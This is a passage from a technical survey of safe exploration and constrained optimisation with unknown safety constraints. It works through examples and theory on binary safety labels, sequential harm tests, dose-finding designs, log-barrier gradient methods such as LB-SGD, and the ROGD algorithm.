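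This argument holds only if the signal at safe actions is a bare label. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) describes experiments in which an unsafe setting breaks the equipment before the value can be measured. The experimenter sees the actual value at safe settings and only "failed" at unsafe ones. A learner that is never unsafe loses no information, because it receives a number every time.

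Allowing the learner a small failure probability δ helps surprisingly little. Suppose the losses are uninformative, fix the learner's random choices, and list the actions it would play if every label were "safe". Under a candidate constraint g, the learner follows this list until it reaches an action that is unsafe under g, so it fails under exactly those candidates that make some action on the list unsafe. An unbroken run of "safe" labels would rule out these same candidates. So for any probability weights on the candidates, the average weight that "safe" labels can rule out equals the average failure probability, which is at most δ.

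In the running example, the constraint is ax − 1 ≤ 0 with a between 1 and 4. If all the weight is on a = 4, the learner leaves the interval [0, 0.25] with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and a true a of 2, it stays in the interval for the whole run with probability at least 95 percent. If it stays, its regret over 10,000 rounds is at least 2,500, the same bound as when no failure was allowed.

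Even if the guarantee had to hold only on average over a uniformly distributed a, a learner allowed a 5 percent failure probability could try actions only up to 1/3.85, or about 0.26. To reach 0.5, it would have to accept a failure probability of two thirds.

### The value of an unsafe query

Kim and colleagues also classify problems by the number of unsafe evaluations the experimenter can tolerate. In much of the literature this number is zero, but it may be relatively large where a failure is fairly harmless, such as the crash of an expensive simulation.

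In the running example, the difference between zero and one is enormous. A learner that may fail once can start at 0.25 and raise its action by 0.002 in every round until a label reads "unsafe", then go back to the last safe action for good. The climb takes about 125 rounds and adds about 16 to the regret. The final action is at most 0.002 below the boundary, so the remaining rounds add at most 20. The total is at most about 36 instead of 2,500, in exchange for one action that exceeds the limit by about 0.004. (More generally, a step of order 1/√T gives regret of order √T here.)

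When unsafe queries carry no penalty, exact labels are enough to solve convex problems in any dimension. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (Lee, Sidford and Vempala, 2017) shows how to minimise a convex function over a convex set K using only function values and yes-or-no answers about whether a point belongs to K. The algorithm is given a small ball inside K and a larger ball containing K. The small ball resembles a known safe action with positive slack.

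The main step uses yes-or-no answers to construct a plane that separates an infeasible point x from approximately all of the feasible set K.

1. The algorithm starts near the centre of the small ball and travels in the direction of x. It finds the point where it leaves K by binary search.
2. It repeats the search from starting points shifted slightly along each coordinate.
3. The differences between the distances travelled indicate how the boundary tilts, and the algorithm computes the plane from them.

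The boundary of K may have corners, where such differences would be misleading. The algorithm therefore computes them in a tiny box at a random location, because a convex function is close to linear on almost every sufficiently small box.

Finding one plane takes about d membership queries in d dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. A standard cutting-plane method, which uses each plane to discard part of the space, needs about d planes, for a total of about d² queries. Lee and colleagues report that the classical reduction appeared to need at least d¹⁰ queries, and that later methods based on random walks reduced this to d^4.5.

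A binary search must query points on both sides of the boundary to locate it, so a learner that had to play every point it queried would repeatedly violate the constraint. Although one bit per query is enough for optimisation, exact labels are useless to the safe learner because it cannot query unsafe points.

### Asking about actions without taking them

Unrestricted queries are unrealistic for a robot in an unfamiliar house, because it can't describe a room it hasn't entered. Bennett and colleagues compromise by allowing labels between episodes for actions the learner didn't take in states it has already visited. Their algorithm, SABRE, learns from these labels.

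SABRE keeps a version space, the set of safety functions that fit all labels so far. For each action, the disagreement region contains the states where some of these functions classify the action as safe and others classify it as unsafe. These are the states whose safety remains uncertain in the earlier comparison of labels with noisy values.

Bennett and colleagues reject an obvious method, in which the learner pursues the task, switches to the known safe policy when it reaches a state in the disagreement region, and asks for labels afterwards. The learner might rarely visit the states whose labels matter, so nobody could say how fast the region would shrink. The number of label requests would also be hard to bound, since the learner's behaviour and the mix of states it sees could change in every episode.

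SABRE instead searches for disagreement, using two nested loops. Each pass through the outer loop starts by fixing the class of policies that are safe under every remaining candidate. The inner loop then repeats two steps.

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, restricted to this class, looks for a policy that reaches the disagreement region as often as possible. The task reward plays no part.
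2. The learner runs that policy for a batch of episodes and asks for labels only where the candidates still disagree.

The outer loop runs H times, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Roughly speaking, the learner uses the first pass to determine which actions are safe in the states where episodes begin. It can then take those actions, reach the states that follow, and query them in the second pass. After h passes, it has enough information about the first h steps of any safe policy, up to a small error. It optimises the task reward only at the end, again using only policies that are safe under every remaining candidate.

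The safety guarantee holds with certainty, both during training and for the final policy, provided that the true safety function belongs to the candidate class, the labels are correct, and the learner starts with a safe policy. For the cleaning robot, that policy could be to stay still. One wrong label could remove the true function from the version space and so invalidate the guarantee.

The final policy is also within ε of the best safe one with probability at least 1 − δ, under further assumptions that limit the complexity of the environment and the candidate class. The number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε, whereas the number of labels grows as H²·log(1/ε), up to further logarithmic factors. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the episodes by at least 100 but the labels by only about three.

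Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulated environment with five steps per episode and four actions. One path gave high reward but little information about safety, while another gave low reward and more information. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions, queried labels for about 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs it encountered, and ended with a near-optimal policy. A standard algorithm that ignored safety performed equally well at the task but took many unsafe actions during training. The experiment was a proof of concept, and it used a reinforcement learning algorithm without the guarantees that the theorem requires.

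The cautious action is sometimes also the informative one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025) consider a hospital that can either pay for a test that reveals whether a patient is sick or predict the answer from symptoms. Testing rules out a misclassification and gives the hospital a label to learn from. The algorithm tests whenever a patient's estimated risk is too close to 50%, and needs only on the order of √T more tests than a comparable policy that knows the true risk model. With high probability, the running error rate stays below a chosen level throughout. This doesn't guarantee safety in every round, because individual patients may still get a wrong prediction.

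### Noisy labels

As with the logistic labels described earlier, the learner can get information about g from how often a noisy sensor raises an alarm, even without doing anything unsafe.

Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, work out how much. They estimate the mean of a distribution from bits that record only whether each observation lies below a threshold. Suppose the observations are Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ, and the mean lies z standard deviations from the threshold. Then the information per bit, relative to a full observation, is

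φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a safety label, the threshold is zero and the mean is g(x), so z is the distance inside the boundary in units of the noise. The formula gives the following figures.

| Distance inside the boundary | Share of "unsafe" labels | Information relative to a reading | Labels needed per reading |
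|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 1σ | 16% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 0.015 | 69 |
| 5σ | 0.00003% | 0.000008 | about 130,000 |

Replacing readings with labels loses very little information at the boundary. Far inside it, nearly every label is "safe", and the learner has to wait a long time for an "unsafe" one. In the running example, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the action 0.25 lies five standard deviations inside the boundary. Matching the precision of 100 readings there would take about 13 million labels.

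More noise would help, because it would make "unsafe" labels common enough to count. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 4,100 labels at the same action would be enough. As the noise shrinks to zero, the noisy label approaches the exact one, and the information in a label at any action strictly inside the boundary also shrinks to zero.

To infer the slack from labels at a single action, the learner needs to know the noise scale. If 2.3 percent of the labels are "unsafe", the slack could be 0.2 with a noise scale of 0.1, or 0.02 with a noise scale of 0.01. For a linear constraint, labels at two different actions can distinguish these cases if the learner knows the shape of the noise distribution.

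The figure of 13 million overstates what safety requires. To move up safely, the learner only has to rule out the dangerous values of a, not estimate a precisely. Those values would often produce "unsafe" labels. If a were 4, for example, half the labels at 0.25 would be "unsafe".

Suppose the learner sees 100 "safe" labels in a row at 0.25. At 97.5 percent confidence, this rules out every a above 3.28, because the chance of an alarm would then exceed 3.6 percent per label. The learner can therefore certify actions up to about 0.305. Two more batches without an alarm, each at the highest certified action, raise this limit to 0.37 and then 0.45. If the true a is 2, an alarm is very unlikely in the first two batches and has a chance of about 40 percent in the third. At 0.45 the learner is within one standard deviation of the boundary, where a label gives nearly half as much information as a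 reading.

With noisy labels, the learner therefore starts more slowly, needing a few hundred rounds here compared with about a hundred for readings. After that, the disadvantage is only a constant factor. As before, these are single checks, and a guarantee for the whole run would need wider intervals.

Sridharan and Yoo extend regret bounds to generalised linear signals, which include logistic labels. They also consider a learner that faces several constraints but is told only one of them, drawn at random with odds that rise exponentially with each constraint's value. This signal, too, varies with g at safe actions, so the learner can get information from it without violating a constraint.

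### Harm events with a limited probability

For a harm event, the constraint limits the probability of harm. Let D be 1 if harm occurs after an action and 0 otherwise, and let g be the probability of harm minus the permitted level. Then D minus the permitted level is a noisy value of g. The error has mean zero, but it takes only two values and its size depends on the action.

Methods for noisy values apply to safe-or-unsafe labels if the probability of harm has the structure they assume. For example, *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) lists binary failure indicators among the signals its linear model covers. The learner has a strictly safe baseline action but need not know its slack, the margin by which it satisfies the constraint, because it can estimate a lower bound from the same feedback.

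The running example takes this form if the probability of harm is ax/10 and the permitted level is 0.1, which again gives ax ≤ 1. At x = 0.25 and a = 2, harm occurs in 5 percent of rounds. After 100 rounds, the estimate of a has a standard error of about 0.87, compared with 0.04 for the numerical readings used earlier. Reducing the standard error to 0.04 takes about 47,500 rounds, during which harm occurs roughly 2,400 times. The learner still satisfies the constraint in every round, because "per-round safety" here limits the probability of harm in each round and not the total number of accidents.

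If the permitted probability of harm is zero, the learner faces the same problem as with exact labels. Safe actions never cause harm, so a learner that plays only certified actions observes only zeros.

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, limit the number of unsafe actions rather than requiring every round to be safe. The learner chooses from a finite set of machines, each with its own unknown probability of harm. It has no machine it knows to be safe, and results from one machine give no information about another, so it can discover which machines are unsafe only by using them.

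When no harm is acceptable, the learner discards a machine the first time it causes any. A machine that causes harm in 1 percent of uses lasts 100 uses on average, and the learner never discards a flawless machine. When some harm is acceptable, the learner needs a test. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) defines one using a permitted harm probability μ and a margin ε. For each machine, the learner keeps a running score that compares two hypotheses, a harm probability of μ and one of μ − ε.

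- Each harm adds log(μ/(μ − ε)) to the score.
- Each harmless use subtracts log((1 − μ + ε)/(1 − μ)).
- The learner discards the machine once the score reaches log(1/α), where α is the tolerated chance of discarding a machine that is safe by at least the margin.

For μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, each harm adds 0.69, each harmless use subtracts 0.05, and the limit is 2.30. Four harms in a row are enough to discard a new machine.

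This is a one-sided version of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from 1945. Wald's test stops when the evidence favours either hypothesis, whereas this one never declares a machine safe. On an unsafe machine the score drifts upwards, so the learner eventually discards the machine with probability one. The expected number of uses before that is at most

1 + log(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε),

where kl(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how easily data distinguish the two probabilities.

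With the numbers above, the bound is about 112 uses per unsafe machine, however long the game lasts. No such guarantee applies either way to a machine whose probability of harm lies between μ − ε and μ. Narrowing the margin raises the bound, to about 1,180 uses with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05. The bound is loose for very dangerous machines, and a sharper version of the same calculation gives about 112 uses if the true probability of harm is 0.2.

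A finite bound can still allow a lot of harm. In one simulation, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada used 1,000 machines with harm probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. About half were unsafe, so at α = 0.1 the bound permits some 56,000 uses of unsafe machines in total. The actual number was lower, but they say in the later paper that unsafe events during training are unavoidable in their setting. Their "certainty" is only that every unsafe machine will eventually be detected.

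The 2021 paper extends the approach to problems in which harm may appear several steps after the action that made it inevitable. The learner marks a state-action pair as unsafe if it leads directly to harm or to a state where every action is already marked unsafe. If the learner can sample any unmarked pair, the expected number of samples needed to find all unsafe pairs is again finite. The bound on this number grows with the number of pairs and the longest delay, and as the least likely transition becomes rarer.

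### Dose finding

Doctors face harm events in phase I trials, which test a drug's safety at increasing doses. In the traditional "3+3" design, they start by treating three patients at the lowest dose. If none has a severe toxic reaction, they move to the next dose. If one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and move up only if none of these reacts. Doctors stop raising the dose if two or more patients react at the current one, and they usually recommend the dose below it.

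Unlike the machines, the doses have an order. Doctors assume that toxicity rises with the dose, so a low dose is a sensible starting point and a bad result at one dose counts against all higher ones. With a toxicity probability of p, the chance of moving up from a dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

The probability of moving to the next dose is about 91 percent for p = 0.1, 49 percent for p = 0.3 and 17 percent for p = 0.5. If three successive doses have these toxicities and the acceptable limit is 0.3, the third dose is unsafe, and the trial reaches it with probability 0.91 × 0.49, or about 45 percent.

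The design is therefore far from a 95 percent guarantee of per-round safety. If three patients have no reaction, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the toxicity rate is still 63 percent, and ruling out a rate above 30 percent would take nine such patients. Even with nine, doctors could certify only the dose those patients received. To certify the next dose in advance, they would also need a limit on how steeply toxicity can rise between doses, much as SafeOpt needs its bound L.

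*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) uses causal structure to find mobile network settings that meet service requirements with at least a given probability. Each trial of a setting shows whether the network met the requirements. The method first infers an initial safe region from passive observation and a known causal graph of 220 variables. It then expands the region through deliberate changes chosen with a Gaussian process. On a 5G testbed, it needed up to ten times fewer samples than methods that ignored the causal structure. Because the gain came from that structure, a comparison of signals would have to hold it fixed.

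### When the learner designs the bit

Research on bandits with limited communication shows how much a learner can do with single bits when it can choose the question. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (Luong, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the action with the highest mean reward when the learner picks a threshold before each trial and is told only whether the reward is above (or below) it.

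Their method draws the threshold at random, with values near a rough guess of the mean more likely. It then weights each "yes" by the inverse of the probability density at the threshold drawn. The average of the weighted answers estimates the mean reward, with a small bias from ignoring extreme values. The method needs about log(σ/Δ) times as many trials as a learner that sees the rewards themselves, where σ bounds the standard deviation of the rewards and Δ is the gap between the best action and the others. For σ/Δ = 100 this factor is about 4.6, ignoring constants. Luong and colleagues prove that some such factor is unavoidable if the learner knows only a bound on the variance.

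A learner can sometimes do well with less than one bit per trial. In *Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sends out instructions for a batch of B actions and then receives a single bit, computed by a rule the learner chooses. The bit might indicate, for example, whether the batch's average reward exceeded a threshold. One of their algorithms has regret of order dB + d√T, up to logarithmic factors. With T = 1,000,000 rounds and batches of B = 1,000, the learner receives only 1,000 bits. The two terms are then equal, so the regret has the same order as if the learner had seen every reward.

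Lau and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order B·min(d, log K) for K actions (as long as this is less than T), which holds even without noise. In the worst case, the learner needs about log K bits to identify the best action and has to wait a whole batch for each bit. This delays learning but does not prevent it.

These bandit problems have no safety constraint, so the learner may try any action and set the threshold where the answer is most uncertain. A safety label's threshold is fixed at g = 0, so the learner can make the label less predictable only by moving towards the boundary.

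If the label switched slightly before the limit, the learner could find the limit without taking an unsafe action. Suppose that in the running example an exact warning light comes on when g exceeds −0.04. If the light stays off at 0.25, then 0.25a is at most 0.96, so every action up to 0.25/0.96, or about 0.26, is safe. The learner plays that action and repeats the argument. On the sixteenth step it reaches 0.4804, where the light comes on although the action is still safe. It can then find the exact switching point by binary search between its last two actions, both of them safe, and compute a from it. This adds about 3 to the regret, compared with 2,500 for an exact label at the limit.

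## Noisy values and noisy gradients in one algorithm, 2019 to 2022

Some learners can observe gradients as well as values. For example, a learned model of a robot can predict how the risk of a collision changes with each parameter of the robot's controller. Analysing one algorithm with and without gradients is the cleanest way to measure how much they help. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Usmanova, As, Kamgarpour and Krause, does this for LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent).

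LB-SGD minimises a fixed loss f subject to one or more constraints g_i(x) ≤ 0, which may be curved, unlike those of Safe Frank-Wolfe. The learner knows none of these functions, but it starts from a known safe action with positive slack and knows a bound M on how quickly the gradients can change. Each measurement returns a noisy value of every function and, in one version of the problem, a noisy gradient as well. Both versions require every measured action to be safe, with high probability over the whole run. The goal is to find a single good action, so the results give the number of measurements needed rather than a bound on regret.

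### The barrier and its two ingredients

A logarithmic barrier is a penalty that grows without limit as an action approaches the constraint boundary from inside. LB-SGD adds one for each constraint and minimises

B(x) = f(x) − η Σ log(−g_i(x)),

where the positive number η sets the strength of the penalty. In the running example, with loss −x and true constraint 2x − 1 ≤ 0, this is −x − η·log(1 − 2x), which is smallest at x = 0.5 − η. With η = 0.05 the algorithm would therefore aim for 0.45, where the loss is 0.05 above the best possible. A smaller η moves the target closer to the boundary.

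The gradient of the barrier function is

∇B(x) = ∇f(x) + η Σ ∇g_i(x)/(−g_i(x)).

The algorithm needs both the constraint gradient in the numerator, which gives the direction in which the barrier pushes, and the constraint value in the denominator, which determines how hard it pushes.

Errors in the constraint's value and in its gradient have very different effects. The margin at x is −g_i(x). At x = 0.45 the margin is 0.1 and the barrier term is 0.05 × 2/0.1 = 1, which cancels the loss gradient of −1. If the learner overestimates the constraint gradient by 0.05, the barrier term rises to 1.025, but if it underestimates the margin by the same amount, the term doubles to 2.

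The barrier multiplies a gradient error by η/margin and a value error by roughly η/margin². Near the solution the margin is of order η, so gradients must be accurate to order η and values to order η². Averaging n readings reduces the error by a factor of √n, so each step takes about 1/η² noisy gradients and 1/η⁴ noisy values. The values therefore determine how many measurements the learner needs, even when it can observe gradients.

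### A step that keeps half the margin

LB-SGD moves against its estimate of ∇B. For every constraint, it limits the length of the step to

margin/(2|θ| + √(M·margin)),

where θ is the slope of the constraint in the direction of the step. A step of length s can raise the constraint by at most |θ|s + Ms²/2, and this limit keeps that increase below half the margin. The next action is then safe if the current one is. With noisy measurements, the algorithm uses a lower confidence bound for the margin and an upper one for the slope. A second limit on the step keeps the algorithm from overshooting where the barrier curves sharply.

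At x = 0.25 in the example, the margin is 0.5 and the slope is 2. If the learner assumes M = 1, the step limit is 0.5/4.71, or about 0.106. *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) introduced the predecessor of LB-SGD, which instead uses the steepest slope considered possible. If that slope is 4, the step limit is only 0.0625. The measured gradient helps with safety as well as direction, because it can show that the constraint rises more slowly than the worst case.

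If the margin halved at every step, the algorithm would eventually stall at the boundary. The barrier prevents this by pushing the iterates away more strongly as the margin shrinks, and the proof shows that the margin stays above cη for some constant c. This bound requires that, wherever several constraints are close to binding, some direction leads away from all of them. Convex problems with positive slack always satisfy this condition.

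Even in the most favourable case, the LB-SGD paper's formula gives a constant c of only about 0.04 for one constraint and 0.0000003 for four. The number of values per step grows as 1/c⁴, so the theoretical batch sizes are far too large to use with several constraints. The rates below describe how the number of observations needed grows with accuracy and dimension, but leave out these constants.

### Estimating gradients from nearby values

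Without gradient measurements, the learner estimates slopes from differences between nearby values, as in the earlier multi-point example. For a linear constraint, this estimate is correct on average at any distance ν between the two actions, but for a curved constraint it can be biased. For example, the constraint 4x² − 1 ≤ 0, which also has its boundary at 0.5, has slope 2 at x = 0.25, but the two-point estimate averages 2 + 4ν. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each reading, the errors are as follows.

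| Distance ν | Bias | Noise, one pair | Noise, average of 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 141 | 1.4 |

Moving the points closer reduces the bias because the constraint curves less between them. It also increases the noise, since the learner divides the same random error by a smaller distance. With 10,000 pairs, the best distance is about 0.019, where bias and noise are both about 0.075. Halving both requires half the distance and sixteen times as many pairs. An accuracy of ε therefore requires about 1/ε⁴ pairs, whereas averaging noisy gradients requires about 1/ε² measurements.

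In several dimensions, the 2019 algorithm measures a small distance away along each coordinate. LB-SGD instead picks random directions s of length 1 and averages

d·s·(F(x + νs) − F(x))/ν,

where F is a noisy reading and d is the dimension. The factor d compensates for the fact that a random direction captures only part of the gradient. If the true gradient in two dimensions is (2, 0), for example, the direction (1, 0) gives (4, 0) and the direction (0, 1) gives (0, 0), with the correct average. The bias is at most νM, while the measurement noise contributes a variance of at most 4d²σ²/(nν²) for n pairs and noise level σ.

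A gradient estimate that is right only on average is not enough to certify that a particular step is safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes this point about earlier methods that use one random direction per step, since their estimate may be far from the true gradient no matter how many readings they take along that direction. Its own algorithm, like LB-SGD, averages over many directions before each step.

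The learner also has to play the nearby actions, so they must be safe too. LB-SGD limits their distance with the same formula it uses for the step, but replaces the slope |θ| with the full length of the constraint gradient, because a random direction may point straight at the boundary. It also samples directions of fixed length, because Gaussian sampling, a common alternative, would occasionally place a measurement far outside the safe set.

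Near the solution, where the margin is of order η, safety limits ν to order η. The bias requirement already imposes a limit of that order, so keeping the nearby measurements safe doesn't change the exponent of ε in the final bound.

### Fresh noise and shared noise

The table applies when every reading has its own random error, a setting called one-point feedback. Under two-point feedback, the learner can measure two actions with the same error, for example by testing two controllers in a simulator under identical simulated weather. If both readings are 0.07 too high, their difference is exact, so the learner can choose actions that are very close together without amplifying the noise.

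The term "two-point" is confusing because it can describe either the feedback or an estimator that subtracts one reading from another. LB-SGD uses a two-point estimator with one-point feedback. A one-point estimator would omit the reading at x and use only d·s·F(x + νs)/ν. For the curved constraint at x = 0.25 with ν = 0.01, this gives about −73 in one direction and 77 in the other, even without noise. Their average is the correct slope of 2, but estimating it takes many readings.

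Shared noise does not make the constraint value more accurate, because a single reading is still 0.07 too high. LB-SGD would therefore still need about 1/ε⁴ readings per step to estimate the constraint values.

The algorithm in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies a log barrier to the training of language models. It generates two responses from slightly different models with the same random seed. The responses are identical until the models first choose different words, which greatly reduces the variance of the difference between the responses. Each step then needs about d³/ε³ pairs to estimate the gradients, but still needs 1/ε⁴ responses to estimate the margins.

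In total, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵ responses, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term matches the rate for the same kind of problem with explicit numerical signals, for which the paper cites *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023). Human judges give only yes-or-no answers, so the algorithm also needs many judgements per response, and the leading term for judgements is 1/ε⁸. The terms without d dominate only at high accuracy. With eight adjustable parameters (d = 8) and equal constants, the first term for responses is larger than the second only when ε is below about 0.002.

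### The price of the missing gradient

The table gives the number of measurements LB-SGD needs, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For convex problems, ε is the distance from the lowest safe loss. For non-convex problems, the algorithm finds only an approximately stationary point, which roughly means that no small safe move would improve the loss much. The last column gives rates for methods that are given the constraints but only noisy values of the loss.

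| Problem | Steps | Noisy values and gradients | Noisy values only | Values only, constraints known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁷ | d²/ε⁷ | d/ε⁴ (shared noise) |
| Convex | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | d²/ε⁶ | d²/ε³ |
| Strongly convex | 1/ε | 1/ε⁵ | d²/ε⁵ | d²/ε² |

Without gradient measurements, the algorithm needs d² times as many measurements, or 100 times as many in ten dimensions, but the power of ε is unchanged. This is because the barrier requires 1/ε⁴ noisy values per step even with gradients, and estimating the gradients takes d²/ε⁴. A method that works with less accurate values might benefit much more from gradient measurements.

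The learner that observes only values also lacks the gradient of the loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint signal. The d² factor would remain even if the loss gradient were available, because in LB-SGD's analysis, estimating the constraint gradients would still take d²/ε⁴ readings per step. The count also treats a value and its d-dimensional gradient as one measurement. Counting each number separately would reduce the gap from d² to roughly d.

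The bounds also depend on other assumptions. The 2019 algorithm also used only noisy values, but its bound was d³/ε⁷ for a looser definition of stationarity. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2020) studies constraints that need not be smooth, for which the LB-SGD paper gives a rate of d³/ε⁹.

### How much of the cost is due to safety

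In both convex rows, LB-SGD needs 1/ε³ times as many readings as the methods that know the constraints. The LB-SGD paper attributes this increase to staying safe when the constraints are unknown. In the non-convex row, the extra factor is d/ε³, partly because the comparison method can measure two points with the same noise, while LB-SGD gets fresh noise with each reading. With noisy gradients, the paper compares its non-convex rate of 1/ε⁷ with a lower bound of 1/ε⁴ for unconstrained problems and again finds an extra factor of 1/ε³.

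A later method needs fewer measurements, so the safety requirement does not account for all of the extra measurements. Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, also use noisy values and gradients and keep every query safe. Their method needs about 1/ε² measurements for strongly convex problems, 1/ε⁴ for convex ones and 1/ε⁶ for non-convex ones.

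Their method minimises f(x) + λg(x), where a larger multiplier λ penalises moving towards the limit more heavily. If the loss in the running example is (x − 1)², the minimiser is x = 1 − λ, so every λ of at least 0.5 gives a safe action. For example, λ = 0.75 gives x = 0.25. The method starts with a large λ and lowers it in steps small enough that the next minimiser stays within a ball around the current action that it can certify as safe. The constraint value never appears in a denominator, so an accuracy of order ε is enough.

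The basic method handles only one constraint. To handle several, Usmanova and Levy replace them with a smooth approximation of their maximum, which adds a factor of 1/ε. The method then still beats LB-SGD on convex problems and matches it on non-convex ones. LB-SGD's large exponents therefore come partly from dividing by a noisy number.

### Experiments

The synthetic experiments in the LB-SGD paper use only noisy values. On a quadratic loss with linear constraints in two to four dimensions, the paper compares LB-SGD with SafeOpt, a faster heuristic version of SafeOpt, and LineBO, which searches along one line at a time. In four dimensions, LB-SGD needed fewer measurements than the other methods. It ran in 0.8 seconds, compared with 213 seconds for the SafeOpt heuristic and 41 seconds for LineBO. On a non-convex problem of the same size, it beat the SafeOpt heuristic but only matched LineBO.

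In 10 and 20 dimensions, LB-SGD outperformed LineBO when the solution lay on the constraint boundary, where few directions allow a safe improvement and LineBO can get stuck. In 20 dimensions, LB-SGD took under 3 seconds and LineBO took about 17 minutes. LineBO remained efficient when the solution was well inside the safe set.

These results suggest that the method is practical, but they do not test its rates. The batches were tiny, with two measurements per step in the four-dimensional quadratic problem, where the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001.

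A larger experiment used gradients from a learned model to train simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The policy had about 588,400 parameters. Training began on an easier task with a larger goal area, so that the policy would be safe at the start of the harder one. LB-SGD then kept all three types of robot within the safety limit, while a standard method based on multipliers violated it after the switch to the harder task. LB-SGD's final task performance was slightly lower. The model's errors biased its gradients, so the formal guarantee did not apply.

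*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a similar trade-off in a test with simulated judges and a language model with eight trainable parameters. Its barrier method raised a helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 and tried no policy that measured as unsafe. A multiplier method reached 2.94, but 43.5 percent of its policies had negative estimated safety margins.

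### Regret and the missing lower bound

A learner facing a fixed convex loss could turn LB-SGD's guarantee into a regret bound by running the algorithm first and then repeating the action it finds. The search adds regret of at most order 1/ε⁶, and the remaining rounds add εT. Balancing the two gives regret of order T^(6/7), ignoring d and logarithmic factors. This is worse than the T^(2/3) of SO-PGD, which also handles changing losses but relies on linear constraints. The conversion fails if the loss changes, because the action found may no longer be good.

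The LB-SGD paper reports no known lower bound for safe optimisation under unknown constraints, and none seems to have appeared by late 2026. Sridharan and Yoo prove that regret must grow in proportion to T in some problems where the learner could not certify a new action even if it knew the constraint perfectly on the certified ones. Their result sets no rate for LB-SGD's problem, where the bound on curvature lets the learner expand the certified set from any action with a positive margin.

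The best available lower bound comes from the easier problem in which the constraints are known. Ohad Shamir proved in 2013 that a learner with only noisy loss values needs on the order of d²/ε² measurements in the worst case, even for convex losses. LB-SGD's bound for convex problems with only noisy values is d²/ε⁶, which is larger by a factor of 1/ε⁴. Shamir's result shows that the factor d² is unavoidable when the loss gradient is missing, but not whether it is also unavoidable when only the constraint gradient is missing.

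## Exact gradients at the played action, 2024 to 2025

LB-SGD uses most of its measurements to average out noise. With exact measurements, one value and one gradient of the constraint per round are enough to keep every action safe and hold regret to order √T, even when an adversary picks a new convex loss each round. Hutchinson and Alizadeh proved this in 2024 for a fixed constraint whose curvature lies between known limits. Their algorithm, Restrained Online Gradient Descent (ROGD), has no exploration phase. Because there is no noise, its safety guarantee holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ.

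### Two balls from one reading

ROGD assumes that the learner knows two positive numbers, M and L. The constraint is M-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola with second derivative M. It is also L-smooth, so it curves no faster than a parabola with second derivative L. Once the learner has played x_t and read the value and gradient there, it knows that every other action x satisfies

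g(x_t) + ∇g(x_t)ᵀ(x − x_t) + (M/2)‖x − x_t‖² ≤ g(x) ≤ g(x_t) + ∇g(x_t)ᵀ(x − x_t) + (L/2)‖x − x_t‖².

The action x is certainly safe if the right-hand side is at most zero, and certainly unsafe if the left-hand side is positive. The actions that pass the test with L form the pessimistic set, and those that pass the weaker test with M form the optimistic set.

Completing the square shows that both sets are balls intersected with the known set of actions. The outer ball has centre x_t − ∇g(x_t)/M and radius √(‖∇g(x_t)‖² − 2M·g(x_t))/M. Replacing M with L gives the inner ball.

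The linear constraint of the running example has no curvature, so this example uses the earlier curved one, 4x² − 1 ≤ 0, whose boundary is also at 0.5. Its second derivative is 8, but the learner knows only that it lies between 4 and 16. At x = 0.25, the learner observes a value of −0.75 and a slope of 2. The inner ball then reaches up to 0.456 and the outer ball up to 0.541.

A learner that starts exactly on the boundary can still use these sets. The value there is zero, but the inner ball has radius ‖∇g(x_t)‖/L, and the gradient shows which way is inwards. (If the gradient is zero as well, strong convexity implies that the starting point is the only safe action.)

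### The algorithm

ROGD tracks two points, the action x_t it plays and an optimistic point x̃_t it never plays. Both start at the known safe action. Each round goes as follows.

1. Play x_t and observe the loss gradient ∇f_t(x_t), the constraint value g(x_t) and the constraint gradient ∇g(x_t).
2. Compute the outer and inner balls from the constraint value and gradient.
3. Take a gradient step from the optimistic point, to x̃_t − η∇f_t(x_t), and move to the nearest point of the outer ball. This gives x̃_{t+1}.
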